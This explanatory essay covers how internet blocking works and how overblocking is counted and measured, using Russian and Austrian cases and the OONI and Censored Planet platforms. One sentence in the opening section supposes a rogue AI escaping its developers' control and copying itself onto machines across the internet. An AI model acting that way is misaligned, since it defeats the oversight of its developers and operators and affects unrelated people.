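# Measuring the Collateral Damage of Network Blocking

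## How network blocking works and what counts as overblocking

Network blocking means deliberately preventing some computers on the internet from communicating with others. Governments order it against sites they consider illegal, courts order it at the request of copyright holders, and companies and network operators use it to keep out spam, malware and attacks. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) cites a survey by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberties, which found some form of website blocking in 40 of 70 countries. Cloudflare is a content delivery network (CDN), a company that serves many customers' sites from shared machines and addresses, and website blocking often affects its customers.

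A block is rarely as precise as the order behind it. The blocker identifies its target (the site, service or machine it means to stop) by a technical identifier, usually an IP address, which is the number the network uses to find a machine, or a domain name such as example.org. Anything else that shares the identifier is blocked too. Overblocking is blocking that reaches sites, services or users other than the target, and collateral damage is the resulting harm to those bystanders. Anyone who tried to cut off a rogue AI, meaning a system outside its developers' and operators' control that had copied itself to machines across the internet, would face the same problem, since those machines would share addresses and networks with unrelated people.

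### One page load and the places to stop it

When a reader types example.org into a browser, the browser sends the name to a resolver, a server that most internet providers run for their own customers. The resolver looks the name up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed directory that maps names to IP addresses. A provider ordered to block a site can set its resolver to give a false answer, often a code meaning that no such name exists. Since 2020, a standard has offered codes that identify names as blocked, censored, filtered or prohibited, but Cloudflare notes that few operators use them. Because this kind of block acts on the name, other sites at the same IP address stay reachable, but the block can affect more than a website. *Blocking and Filtering Considerations* (Barnes 2016), an Internet Architecture Board document, points out that seizing a domain name to act against a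 few web pages also removes the mail and other services that depend on the name.

Once the browser has the IP address, it opens a connection using TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which lets two machines exchange data reliably. The browser sends an opening packet, the server acknowledges it, and the browser acknowledges the server's reply. These packets carry the two machines' IP addresses and port numbers, but not the name example.org. A router can drop every packet bound for the address, which leaves the browser waiting until it gives up. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) reports that some censors instead send back a false error that makes the destination seem unreachable. Both methods block everything at the address, whoever owns it, because the router cannot tell which site the browser wants.

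When a browser opens an encrypted connection using TLS (Transport Layer Security), its first message includes the name of the site it wants in readable form, because a server with many sites at one address has to know which certificate to present. A filter on the path can read this field, called the Server Name Indication (SNI), and cut the connection. This requires deep packet inspection, which examines what packets contain as well as where they are going. Hall, Aaron and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, report that it takes a lot of computation, particularly for QUIC, a newer protocol under which the filter must first extract a key and decrypt the message. SNI filtering is the narrowest method a network can apply to an encrypted site, as long as the operator writes the rule correctly. A rule intended for one subdomain that matches the whole of a popular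 domain will block every site under it.

The browser then sends its HTTP request for a particular page. If the site does not use encryption, a filter can see which page is requested and block only that page. On an encrypted site, the filter cannot see which page is requested because TLS encrypts the request. A blocker who objects to one page on such a site must therefore block the whole site or leave the page accessible, unless the owner agrees to remove it.

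Unlike these methods, throttling lets the connection succeed but slows selected traffic by dropping or delaying packets or by cutting bandwidth. Wendzel and colleagues note that some researchers call this soft blocking. The operator still has to select the traffic by address or name, so throttling carries the same risk to bystanders as an outright block of that address or name.

### Why one address can stand for many sites, or many people

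Since 1997, when a new version of HTTP let browsers specify which site they wanted, one server at one address has been able to host any number of unrelated sites (co-location). Small sites adopted shared hosting because it is cheap. Vladimir Kharitonov, a Moscow publisher, kept his news site about electronic books with DreamHost, an American shared-hosting company. In December 2012, readers in several Russian regions told him they could no longer open it. The telecoms regulator, Roskomnadzor, had put the shared address on its blocking register after Russia's drug control agency ruled against a collection of cannabis-themed folk stories on the same server. In *Case of Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that this had violated his freedom of expression and observed that Russian law had not required the regulator to check whether anyone else used the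 address.

CDNs take address sharing much further. They keep copies of customers' sites on machines around the world and serve them all from a common pool of addresses, so a single address may serve millions of domain names. In September 2022, Cloudflare collected 255,315,270 domain names and looked them up in DNS from five regions. The names resolved to about 16 million addresses, an average of sixteen names per address.

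The number of names per address varies widely around that average. About 7.1 million of those addresses (43.7%) had only one name in the data, and blocking one of them would probably hurt nobody except the target. At the other extreme, fewer than ten addresses covered a fifth of all the names, about 51 million, and a hundred covered almost half. At most 7.1 million names could have had an address to themselves, so at least 97% used only shared addresses. A 2012 report for the British regulator Ofcom gave a similar figure for .com, .net and .org, with 97% of sites on shared addresses, up from 87% in 2002. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in discouraging address blocks, but the data come from public DNS answers and anyone could repeat the count. A more serious limitation is that the count includes every name that resolves, whether or not anybody runs a site there.

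Internet users share addresses too. The older and still dominant version of the internet protocol has too few addresses for every household and phone to have its own, so many providers use carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), which puts many subscribers behind one public address. The provider's equipment tracks which connection belongs to which subscriber, but a website sees only the public address. If the site blocks that address because one subscriber's infected laptop has been sending spam, it also blocks everyone else who shares the address. Unlike the Kharitonov case, in which a website was overblocked, this form of overblocking affects a site's visitors.

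### Overblocking defined

A block has a set of intended targets, *T*, and a set of things it actually cuts off, *B*. Overblocking is the part of *B* outside *T*, and underblocking is the part of *T* outside *B*, the targets that stay reachable. Wendzel and colleagues treat the two as false positives and false negatives, and trace them to imperfect filter rules and to incomplete or outdated lists. One block can produce both. In late August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 Cloudflare IP addresses to stop 14 sites accused of copyright infringement, and thousands of other sites became unreachable in Austria for two days. If one of the 14 had moved to a new address on the second day, the block would have missed it while still cutting off the other sites at its old address.

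Strictly, each member of both sets is a pair: a user and a service that the user can or cannot reach. The pairing matters because a provider may block the right site for the wrong people. Barnes describes a provider that filtered certain routes to comply with a domestic regulation and thereby cut off other providers' customers in jurisdictions where the regulation didn't apply. Counting only the blocked sites would reveal no overblocking in this case.

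Different parties also determine *T* and *B*. In Russia an agency rules on a site, Roskomnadzor enters it in the register, and internet providers (more than 3,500, according to Kharitonov) block it. Кулин, in the talk *Ограничение доступа в России* ("Restricting Access in Russia"), showed that an entry may be a page address, a domain, a pattern covering many domains, or a bare IP address or range, and that providers could enforce an entry for an encrypted site by SNI, IP address or DNS. So the same entry could block far more at a provider without inspection equipment than at one with it. The European Information Society Institute (2017), a Slovak non-profit that intervened in the Kharitonov case, quoted the regulator's head as saying that 50–55% of Russian providers could not analyse traffic and had to block by IP address. Cloudflare's statement that Russia "exclusively used IP addresses"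 is therefore too strong.

Sites also become unreachable for reasons unrelated to blocking, such as a server crash or a cut cable. These outages can be mistaken for blocking, and blocking can be mistaken for an outage. Cloudflare's engineers first took the Austrian block for a partial outage and learned of the court order from the press. Researchers distinguish the two mainly by testing a site from a vantage point, the network location under study, and repeating the test from a place where they expect no blocking, which is called the control measurement. The platforms OONI and Censored Planet use this approach. Barnes leaves accidental blocking through misconfiguration out of his analysis, which suits a document about design choices. A count of affected bystanders should include it, because a badly written SNI rule cuts people off just as a deliberate one does, and the rule would not exist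 without the decision to block.

The amount of overblocking also doesn't show how much harm it causes, because a hospital's booking page and an abandoned blog each add one to the count. Calling that harm a "cost" can be confusing, since much of the literature uses the word for what the blocker spends or loses. Wendzel and colleagues describe a model in which a censor uses a cost function to weigh an action's collateral damage before deciding on it, and they list equipment, staff and lost reputation among a censor's costs. These don't measure what the owner of a blocked shop loses.

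### The unit decides the answer

The amount of overblocking depends heavily on what is counted, as an invented example shows. One address hosts 500 domains, and a provider drops all traffic to it in order to block 10 of them. Another 300 are parked, meaning they are registered but have no site and no visitors. The address receives 10,000 visits a day, 9,000 of them to the 10 targeted domains.

| Unit | Blocked | Targets | Bystanders | Collateral share |
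|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 500 | 10 | 490 | 98% |
| Live sites | 200 | 10 | 190 | 95% |
| Daily visits | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

All three percentages are correct, and which one matters depends on the question. Critics of the block will quote the first and defenders the last. The share of visits comes closest to the disruption users feel in a day, while the share of live sites comes closer to the number of owners with a grievance. The main advantage of counting domains is convenience, since it requires only DNS data and no knowledge of how the domains are used.

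The table's percentages are shares of all blocked domains, so 98% means that nearly every domain behind the address was a bystander. The false-positive rate instead divides wrongly blocked domains by all innocent domains. Against Cloudflare's 255 million domains, 490 wrongly blocked domains come to about two in a million. Because targets are so rare, a filter can have a false-positive rate that looks negligible even when almost everything it blocks is a bystander.

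Published totals for Russia show the same sensitivity. Meduza (2018) reported about 110,000 official decisions to restrict online information in 2017. It also reported that Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group, counted more than 7 million blocked sites, including unlisted sites blocked along with the listed ones.

Counts of blocked sites also depend on whether they include sites that were later restored. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks a Record 417K Websites in 2024* (2025) cites Roskomsvoboda data showing that the authorities restricted 523,000 sites in 2024 and later restored about 106,000. In 2023 they restricted more, 571,000, but only 197,000 remained blocked at the end of the year. Whether 2024 was the worse year therefore depends on whether one counts sites ever blocked or sites left blocked. The regulator counts pages instead. The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M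 Web Pages in 2025* (2026) reports that it announced 1.289 million blocked pages for 2025, a rise of 59%. That implies roughly 811,000 pages for 2024, compared with the 523,000 sites in Roskomsvoboda's data. Pages, sites and domains are different units, and none of these totals shows how long each block lasted. Kharitonov's site was blocked for about three months and the Austrian sites for two days, yet each would count once.

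### Cases that strain the definition

Many sites have several IP addresses, and DNS may give different visitors different ones. If a bystander site has four addresses and a provider blocks one, some visitors can't reach the site while others notice nothing, and a browser that tries a second address may hide the fault. A researcher will count one site lost if blocking any address counts as blocking the site, and none if all four must be blocked. Weighting by the share of lookups that return the blocked address gives a quarter of a site, if lookups are spread evenly. This figure is the most accurate of the three, but it requires data on how often each address comes up and from which places. Without such data, it is fairer to report zero and one as lower and upper bounds.

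Slowing a site creates a similar problem of degree. Russian providers began throttling Twitter on 26 February 2022 and had switched to blocking it by 4 March, according to OONI's *How Internet censorship changed in Russia during the 1st year of military conflict in Ukraine* (2023). In between, Twitter was still in some sense available, and a test that records only success or failure would count it as reachable, along with any unrelated service slowed by the same rule. To include throttling, a researcher has to choose how much loss of speed counts as being cut off, and the size of *B* depends on that choice.

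*T* is harder to determine because it depends on what the blocker intended, and blockers often do not say. Russia never showed Kharitonov or the Court the decision that had blocked his site. Other governments keep their lists secret, and one that wanted to silence a newspaper could do so by blocking an address the newspaper shares with other sites. Suppose that 20 of the 490 bystander domains in the invented example are news sites critical of the government, and that together they draw 800 of the 1,000 bystander visits. If the blocker meant to block them, collateral falls only from 98% to 94% of domains, but from 10% to 2% of visits. Where intent is in doubt, an honest count has to give the results both with and without those sites as targets.

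Inferring a block's intent from its effect can lead to the wrong conclusion. When Russians lost access to Telegram on 3 June 2017, some users concluded that the state had finally blocked it after months of pressure from the regulator. Global Voices traced the interruption to dymoff.space, a domain already on the register, whose owner had changed its DNS settings to point to other sites' addresses. Providers then blocked those addresses, including Telegram's.

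The boundary of the target can be as uncertain as the intent behind the block. In *ECtHR*, a note on the Kharitonov judgment and three others of the same day, Voorhoof (2020) distinguishes collateral blocking, where an innocent site shares an address with the target, from excessive blocking, where the authorities block a whole site because of a single page or file. The European Information Society Institute treated both as collateral blocking. It named Wikipedia, GitHub and Reddit among the services that Russians had lost "due to collateral blocking", but the press reports it cited traced those blocks to particular pages on those services, about drugs or suicide. Nearly all of Wikipedia counts as collateral damage if the target is defined as the page, but none of it does if the target is defined as the whole site.

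A blocked site may have no visitors in the country that blocks it, as when Austria blocks a Peruvian bakery's page. The page is in *B* and outside *T*, so it counts as overblocked, but there may be no collateral damage until someone in Austria tries to visit it. A measure based on visits excludes the page, while one based on rights includes it, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the owner's freedom to publish as well as the public's freedom to read.

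### How 97% of Russia's blocked sites came to count as collateral

The best-known figure on overblocking comes from the European Information Society Institute's submission in the Kharitonov case. Using Roskomsvoboda's data, the institute wrote that by 28 June 2017 Russia had blocked 6,522,629 internet resources, 6,335,850 of them collaterally. That is 97%, or about 34 collaterally blocked resources for each of the remaining 186,779. The institute described its figure as the share blocked "without an adequate legal justification". It is unrelated to Ofcom's 97% figure for shared addresses.

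Under that phrase, any blocked site with no legal order against it is innocent, so blocking it is collateral damage. The reasoning comes from the Convention, which lets a state restrict expression only as prescribed by law. Blocking a site merely because it shares an address with an offender has no such basis, and the owner could not have avoided it by behaving differently.

Counting every unlisted site behind a listed address as overblocked avoids the need to inspect six million sites, because the register shows which ones the authorities listed. Four years earlier, a study reported in The Moscow Times' *State Illegally Blocked 85,000 Websites, Study Says* (2013) had reached a similar result. It found that 741 blocked addresses affected 83,000 sites, while the authorities had listed only 1,392 more by name. The study put the share blocked without a valid reason at 98%.

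The rule misclassifies sites in both directions. A gambling site that broke Russian law would count as innocent if it shared a blocked address and no agency had noticed it yet. The cannabis folk tales count as a legitimate target because an agency had ruled against them, although Kharitonov argued that the stories were comic, that a Russian literary prize had nominated them and that shops had sold them legally in print for years. The Court could judge more accurately than the rule because it had only one site to examine. It found nothing on Kharitonov's site that the blocking law covered and noted that he had no connection with the owners of the other site, but no one examined the 6.3 million in this way.

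Some of those resources were also probably still reachable. The submission relied on Roskomsvoboda's data on blocking by government agencies and reported no tests of whether connections failed. If about half of Russia's providers could filter more narrowly than by address, many of the sites may have stayed open to those providers' customers. But Rostelecom, the largest provider, with 38% of the broadband market, had admitted in 2013 that it could not, so this reduces the figure less than the share of providers suggests. The figure is better read as an estimate of exposure (what a block would reach if applied as written) than as a count of observed blocking (failures recorded by tests on real networks and attributed to a block).

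Such totals are also unstable. Kharitonov told the Court that in October 2017 more than 3.9 million lawful sites were blocked because they shared an address with a targeted site, well below the institute's figure for June. The judgment does not explain the difference. Adding or removing one crowded hosting address from the register can change a total by hundreds of thousands of domain names, which may explain part of the gap. The judges relied on neither number in their own reasoning and wrote only that "millions of websites" had remained blocked solely because they shared an address with an offending one.

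## Telling a block from an ordinary failure: OONI and Censored Planet

Counting observed blocking, unlike estimating exposure, requires records of connections that failed on real networks. Two projects collect and publish such records. *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* (Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai, 2026) describes them as the two largest open sources of global data on which domains people can reach. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) relies on volunteers who run tests on their own devices. Censored Planet, run by a team at the University of Michigan, tests networks from outside.

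### OONI's test, step by step

OONI is a free software project, and anyone can install its app, OONI Probe. According to OONI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it has published more than two billion measurements since 2012. Volunteers in 241 countries and territories have contributed, but coverage depends on who runs the app, on which network and when, and it tends to jump when people notice new blocking.

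The app's website test, Web Connectivity, tries to load sites from a test list in stages. It identifies the device's DNS resolver by looking up a special name whose answer contains the resolver's address. It then asks that resolver for the site's IP addresses, tries to open TCP connections to them, carries out the TLS handshake if the site uses HTTPS, and requests the page. As a control, an OONI server on a network without censorship repeats the steps from the site's DNS lookup onwards.

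The software then compares the two sets of results and classifies any difference by the stage at which it appeared:

- **DNS anomaly:** the two lookups return answers that don't match, or the volunteer's lookup fails in an unexpected way.
- **TCP/IP anomaly:** the volunteer's device cannot connect to the site's addresses, but the control server can.
- **HTTP failure:** the volunteer's request for the page breaks off, but the control's succeeds.
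- **HTTP difference:** both get a page, but not the same one.

The last category needs a rule for how different two pages must be, since many pages change from minute to minute. In OONI's *Web Connectivity*, two pages count as different if their HTTP status codes don't match, or if their lengths, header names and titles all differ. A news site whose front page has grown since the control fetched it will keep its title, so it won't count as different.

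The stage of the failure is a clue to the method of blocking. In February 2021 a volunteer's device in Myanmar received Facebook's correct addresses from DNS, but its connections to them timed out, which suggests a block on the addresses. In February 2023 a device in Pakistan connected to an address for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and the connection broke immediately after the first TLS message, which contains the SNI. OONI treats this pattern as a sign of filtering at the TLS stage. A TCP/IP anomaly, like the one in Myanmar, matters most for measuring collateral damage because it can reveal a block on a shared address. OONI advises researchers to look for collateral damage when these anomalies appear in large numbers, and it found such cases in its data from Myanmar.

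### "Anomaly" and "confirmed"

OONI marks a measurement as an anomaly when the volunteer's result differs from the control in certain ways. It marks a measurement as "confirmed" only when the network returned a known block page or DNS returned an address known to be used for censorship. Both cases depend on a fingerprint, a stored pattern that a person has reviewed. When a volunteer in Iran looked up Instagram in March 2023, the resolver answered 10.10.34.35, a private address that hosts the Iranian block page. That address is among OONI's fingerprints, so the software confirmed the block automatically. A third label, "failed", covers tests that did not run as expected, often because of a software bug or because the site was down.

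Most real blocks stay classified as anomalies, because a timeout or a reset leaves nothing to match with a fingerprint. The number of confirmed blocks in a country therefore depends partly on how much effort has gone into collecting fingerprints there. The Sinar Project's *Is the Website Blocked?* reports that 59 new fingerprints led to the first confirmed blocks in the Philippines, Vietnam and Cambodia. The number also depends on how the censor blocks sites. Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, summarises a 2025 paper that found almost no confirmed blocks in China, because Chinese networks tend to drop connections without showing a block page.

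The opposite error is to read every anomaly as a block. Riedler and colleagues describe an anomaly for chatgpt.com on a German network that turned out to be a false alarm when they checked it by hand. OONI advises researchers to look for the same failure repeated on the same autonomous system (AS), a network under one operator's routing policy, such as an internet provider. It sets no minimum number of measurements. Ideally, it says, volunteers would test every listed site at least once a day, for years, on as many of a country's networks as possible.

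### Censored Planet's tests from outside

Volunteers are hard to recruit and keep, and in some countries they face personal risk. Censored Planet avoids these problems by sending tests from its own machines to existing resolvers, servers and routers in the network under study. It uses four techniques to infer blocking from their replies.

**Satellite** tests DNS by sending a site's name to many open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone on the internet, and comparing their answers with those of trusted resolvers.

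**Quack** looks for filters that read the contents of traffic. It uses echo servers, which return whatever they receive. Quack sends an echo server a message that looks like a request for a sensitive site. If nothing interferes, the same text comes back. If a filter on the path reacts to the site's name, Quack gets a reset, a timeout or a block page instead.

**Hyperquack** does the same with ordinary web servers, which are far more common. It requests a site that the server doesn't host, which should produce a predictable error page, and treats any other response as a possible sign of blocking. For encrypted traffic, it puts the site's name in the SNI field.

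**Augur** tests whether two distant machines can exchange packets, without controlling either. It exploits the identification number that each IP packet carries. Some machines take these numbers from a single counter, which rises by one with every packet they send to anyone. The test works as follows:

1. Augur sends a packet to such a machine in the country under study and reads the number on the reply, say 100.
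2. It sends the site an opening packet with the first machine's address forged as the sender. The site acknowledges it to that machine, which never asked for a connection and so sends back a reset, numbered 101.
3. Augur contacts the machine again. If the reply carries the number 102, the site's packet arrived. If it carries 101, the site's packet never arrived, so something blocked it on the way.

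If the block works in the other direction, the machine's reset never reaches the site. The site then repeats its acknowledgement, the machine sends more resets, and the counter keeps climbing. Machines also send unrelated packets that raise the counter, so Augur repeats the procedure many times and applies a statistical test.

Augur is the only one of the four that can detect a block on a site's IP address. Quack and Hyperquack send their packets to an echo server or an unrelated web server, so a router that drops traffic to the site's own address lets them through. It is unclear whether Censored Planet tests for such blocks. *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues, 2023) lists TCP among the six protocols Censored Planet tests, but Riedler and colleagues name only Satellite and Hyperquack when they describe its tools.

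Censored Planet's founding paper of 2020 reported 21.8 billion data points from more than 200 countries over 20 months. By 2023 the archive held 65 billion, covering 46 months. Censored Planet tests about 2,000 sites, far fewer than OONI, whose volunteers can add any site they like and tested 136,016 different domains between September 2024 and February 2025.

| | OONI | Censored Planet |
|---|---|---|
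| Where the test starts | Volunteers' devices | The project's own machines |
| Sites tested | Test lists, plus any site a volunteer enters | About 2,000 popular and sensitive sites |
| Blocking by DNS | Yes, at whichever resolver the device uses | Yes, at open resolvers |
| Blocking by IP address | Yes | Only with Augur |
| Filtering by site name | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule | Whenever volunteers run the app | Regular |
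| Main gap | Networks without volunteers | What ordinary customers experience |

The gap in the last row is large for DNS. Riedler and colleagues tried to repeat OONI's DNS tests from outside, using the same resolvers, but 31,105 of the 32,217 did not respond. Many internet providers let only their own customers use their resolvers, so the open resolvers that Satellite can query are a poor sample of the ones households use.

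### Failures that look like blocks

A CDN directs each visitor to a nearby machine, so a volunteer in Jakarta and a control server in Europe may receive different addresses for the same site even without censorship. Comparing who owns the addresses only partly solves this. For example, Sundara Raman and colleagues describe how match.com sends British visitors to a separate site with different content on another company's network. Checking the TLS certificate works better. In *Mind the IP Gap* (2025), Martiny, Tanveer and colleagues connected to every address a resolver returned and treated it as genuine if the server presented a valid certificate for the site. They concluded that a resolver had censored a site only if this check failed three times.

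CDNs also cause errors when they refuse test requests. GoDaddy's servers classified some of Censored Planet's requests as part of an attack and returned an "Access Denied" page. Akamai, another large CDN, was a bigger problem. When Hyperquack asked an Akamai server for a site that Akamai also hosted, the server sent a redirect or nothing instead of the expected error page, and earlier studies counted this as censorship. But dismissing every CDN response as harmless would miss real blocking, because Chinese networks answer lookups of blocked names with addresses that belong to companies such as Facebook and Twitter.

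A lookup can fail because a site's own name servers refuse foreign queries. On 11 April 2021, Censored Planet looked up 75 American government and military domains. In the United States, 98% of the lookups returned the correct address, compared with 36% in China. Another 19% of the Chinese lookups ended in a server error. Previous research had traced these errors to the domains' American name servers, which refused queries from Chinese resolvers. An analyst who missed this would mistake the errors for Chinese censorship.

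**General shutdowns.** When Belarus shut down its internet on 9 August 2020, the number of Censored Planet's tests that failed to connect rose about a hundredfold. Control tests, which should always succeed, also failed about ten times as often as before, so the cause was a failure of the network as a whole, not the sudden blocking of many sites. Censored Planet no longer counts a test as censorship if its control failed. OONI has the reverse problem. Volunteers without internet access send no data, so a total shutdown "silences the detector", according to OONI's *User guide*. Outage monitors, which track whole networks, detect total shutdowns better.

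**Dead sites.** A site that has closed fails for everyone, and the control measurement usually reveals this. DNS can hide the closure for a while, because some resolvers keep an old address after the site has gone. *ICLab* (Akhavan Niaki, Cho and colleagues, 2019) therefore counted a missing or unusable DNS answer as manipulation only if control lookups had worked consistently over seven days. A dead site can also be blocked. In March 2023 an OONI test in India confirmed a block on paktimes.com, although the site had closed and the domain was for sale.

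Unrepresentative vantage points can distort measurements of blocking. OONI once reported a confirmed block on the BBC in Australia because the volunteer's device was using a Russian resolver. In Myanmar, some devices used their provider's resolver and recorded DNS blocking, while others used Google's or Cloudflare's public resolvers and recorded address blocking. Researchers concluded that providers were choosing between the two methods, but the providers were applying both at once. Martiny and colleagues found censorship in 0.9% of their US tests and traced it to company networks, which held more than half of their US vantage points.

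Measurements from a correctly located vantage point can also mislead. Riedler and colleagues received Russia's national block page for 3,695 domains when they tested servers in Kyrgyzstan, probably because some Kyrgyz traffic passes through Russia. A tally by country would attribute these blocks to Kyrgyzstan, although Kyrgyz users are the bystanders.

Networks also differ greatly in size. Censored Planet found that several Canadian networks blocked sites related to COVID-19. They included Bell Canada, which carries an estimated 18% of the country's traffic, and the University of Manitoba. Each counts as one network, so the number of networks is a poor measure of how many people a block affected.

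A fault in the test itself can look like a block. When the messaging service Signal changed the root certificate that vouches for its servers, older versions of OONI's app reported valid certificates as invalid. This looked like strong evidence of interference, and the control measurement could not expose the mistake because the fault was in the volunteers' software. As a rule of thumb, OONI's *Ontology*, which defines the terms of its analysis, attributes a failure to the app if it appears across unrelated networks but only in certain versions of the app, and to the network if it appears in every version but on only one network.

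### How many alarms are real

Since blocking is rare, even a good test can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a platform runs 1,000,000 tests, and a network really is blocking the site in 0.5% of them, or 5,000. The test catches 95% of these, which gives 4,750 true alarms. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, which adds 9,950 false ones. Of 14,700 alarms, only 4,750 (32%) are real. In general, if *p* is the share of tests that meet a real block, *s* the share of blocks the test catches and *f* the share of unblocked tests it wrongly flags, then

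share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is small, the result depends mostly on the ratio of *f* to *p*. Here *f* is twice *p*, so about two alarms in three are false. The example's 0.5% is plausible for sites on test lists. Riedler and colleagues classified 0.57% of 486 million remote tests as censored, and some of those were false alarms.

Sundara Raman and colleagues sorted about 1.9 billion Hyperquack results from January to September 2022. Around 104 million differed from the expected error page, but 79 million of these (76%) were either Akamai's normal behaviour or pages known to be unrelated to censorship, such as a website's refusal of foreign visitors. Only 743,396 were known block pages. The rest, mostly timeouts, resets and unexpected status codes, include both real blocks and errors.

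Riedler and colleagues retested DNS anomalies from OONI's data wherever they could reach the resolver. They judged 5,381 pairs of domain and resolver (13%) to be censored and the other 36,127 not to be. The true share was probably higher, because some blocks may have ended before the retest, and the few resolvers that accept queries from outsiders may censor less than internet providers' own resolvers.

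ICLab, a platform that tests mostly through commercial VPN servers (machines that forward traffic so that it appears to come from their location), ran 53.9 million measurements in 62 countries between January 2017 and September 2018. It looked for cases in which two conflicting packets arrived for the same place in a connection, as happens when a device on the path injects a forged reply. It found 19.5 million such cases but could attribute only 143,225 (0.7%) definitely to censorship. To count as definite, a case generally needed evidence of intent as well as of injection, such as a forged reset or a known block page. Harmless causes of conflicting packets include web servers that send slightly different data when they repeat a packet.

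The 0.7% is a minimum, however, because the remaining 99.3% were not all false alarms. Akhavan Niaki and colleagues also recorded 15.6 million network errors that arrived in place of the server's first acknowledgement, and labelled them only "probable censorship". These could be blocks on IP addresses, local faults, or sites that had refused the VPN's address. So the address blocks that matter most for counting bystanders are among the cases ICLab found hardest to classify. VPN servers also sit in commercial data centres, where providers may filter less than they do for households, which would lower ICLab's totals further.

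The best-known direct criticism of OONI's accuracy comes from a 2018 study by Yadav and colleagues. They tested nine large Indian internet providers, checked their findings by hand and judged OONI's results to be grossly inaccurate, then built their own detection methods. Their criticism applies to OONI's software as it was at the time.

### What repetition and correction can do

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test. If the platform in the example counts a block only when two independent tests fail, the 9,950 false alarms fall to about 100, while about 4,500 real blocks remain. That makes 98% of the remaining alarms real. This is why OONI advises looking at measurements in bulk.

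But many of the errors above are not independent. A site that refuses Chinese visitors will refuse them every time, and Akamai's servers repeatedly gave Hyperquack the same unexpected response. If half of the false alarms in the example come from such fixed causes, about 5,000 of them remain after the second test, and only 47% of the remaining alarms are real. Repeating a test removes only random errors, so detecting fixed ones requires other evidence, such as a certificate check or a test from another network.

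If the total matters more than any single case, a researcher can correct for false alarms without identifying them. The true share of blocked tests is (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *a* is the share of tests that raised an alarm. In the example *a* is 1.47%, and the formula gives back the true 0.5%, but only if *f* is accurate. A researcher who believed that the test wrongly flags 1.2% of unblocked sites, when the true rate is 1%, would estimate 0.29%, which is more than 40% too low.

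Nobody can yet supply that value for OONI's current software. In its newer analysis, OONI scores each measurement separately for "blocked", "down" and "ok", because a single anomaly flag mixes up censored sites with broken ones. But it sets the weights by expert judgement and has never checked them against measurements whose true cause is known. A blocked score of 0.9 therefore means that the rule's writer considered the evidence strong, not that 90% of such cases are blocks. OONI singles out one weak rule, which gives a score of 0.75 to any DNS answer that doesn't match the control. It often fires on CDNs that rotate their addresses, and also when there was no control measurement in that hour.

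Other changes have reduced errors. OONI's servers now recompute each verdict instead of using the app's, which vary by version. Recent versions of the website test also try addresses from several DNS sources, including the control server, so they can detect an IP address block even when one DNS answer is false. Censored Planet has separated analysis from data collection, so the team can reprocess its whole archive in less than a day when it learns of a new source of error.

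Riedler and colleagues combined the two approaches. For non-DNS blocking, they kept an OONI anomaly only if a remote test on the same AS also found interference. In the raw data, France and Brazil were among the three countries with the most anomalies. After the cross-check, Iran, China and Russia led and France dropped to 13th. They took this as a sign of success because the new ranking agreed better with Freedom House's ratings. Agreement with those ratings is a weak test, since a method could match them while missing much of the blocking in countries rated free. The United States stayed in the top ten, which they attributed to remaining false alarms.

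### Why the data miss most bystanders

OONI and Censored Planet both draw mainly on test lists that the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, maintains with the help of regional experts. A global list covers sites likely to be censored anywhere, and each country has its own list. Censored Planet adds popular sites.

The choice of list changes the results. ICLab tested the world's 500 most popular sites as well as the global and country lists. In Saudi Arabia, pornography was the largest category of blocked sites on the popular and global lists, but news was the largest on the country list. Dependence on lists is a known weakness of censorship research, and it is more serious for research on overblocking because sites are listed only if they are popular or someone expects a censor to care about them. A plumber's website on a shared server meets neither condition. Popular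 sites are occasionally bystanders, but they are poor stand-ins for small sites because large companies often have their own addresses. A figure such as "2% of listed sites are blocked" therefore doesn't show how many innocent sites are unreachable. Even when a listed site is a bystander, its failure looks the same in the data as a deliberate block.

Testing a random sample of ordinary sites would not solve the problem, because the base rate of blocking is too low. If one ordinary site in 10,000 were collaterally blocked, a million tests would include 100 real blocks. The test in the example would detect 95 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. If the researcher instead tested 1,000 sites at an address that a provider is thought to be blocking, and half of them were really cut off, the same test would raise 475 true alarms and 5 false ones.

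OONI recommends that anyone who suspects collateral damage check whether unrelated domains at the same address stopped working at the same time. It has decided not to automate this check, because the finding depends on other sites and on the blocker's intent, which a person has to investigate. A study of overblocking, such as OONI's study of Spain, therefore has to start with the blocked address and find out which other sites use it.

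## Counting the sites behind a blocked IP address

DNS turns a name into an address but cannot dependably do the reverse. The owner of an address can publish a record naming a host there, but these records are often wrong or missing, and they seldom list every site on a shared server. To learn which sites share a blocked address, a researcher has to look up a very large number of names and keep the ones that resolve to it.

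This procedure is a join between a list of addresses and a list of domains, and it has five steps:

1. Obtain the set of blocked addresses, *X*, from an official list, a leak, or failures that tests have recorded.
2. Look up a large list of domains in DNS and note, for each domain *d*, the set of its addresses, *A*(*d*).
3. Match the two. A domain is partly blocked if some of the addresses in *A*(*d*) are in *X*, and fully blocked if all of them are.
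4. Remove the targets.
5. Classify the rest, to separate working sites with nothing to do with the target from parked names, dead names and further offenders that nobody had listed.

Step 3 has to count each domain once, because many sites have several addresses. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues list the ten addresses that serve the most live domains under .com, .net and .org. Four belong to the website builder Squarespace, with about 9.7 million domains each. They add the ten counts to get over 80 million domains, or 21% of the total. But the four Squarespace counts are nearly identical, as are the counts within each of two pairs of Amazon addresses, which suggests that the addresses in each group serve the same domains. If so, the ten addresses serve closer to 36 million different domains.

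### Co-location from 2002 to 2025

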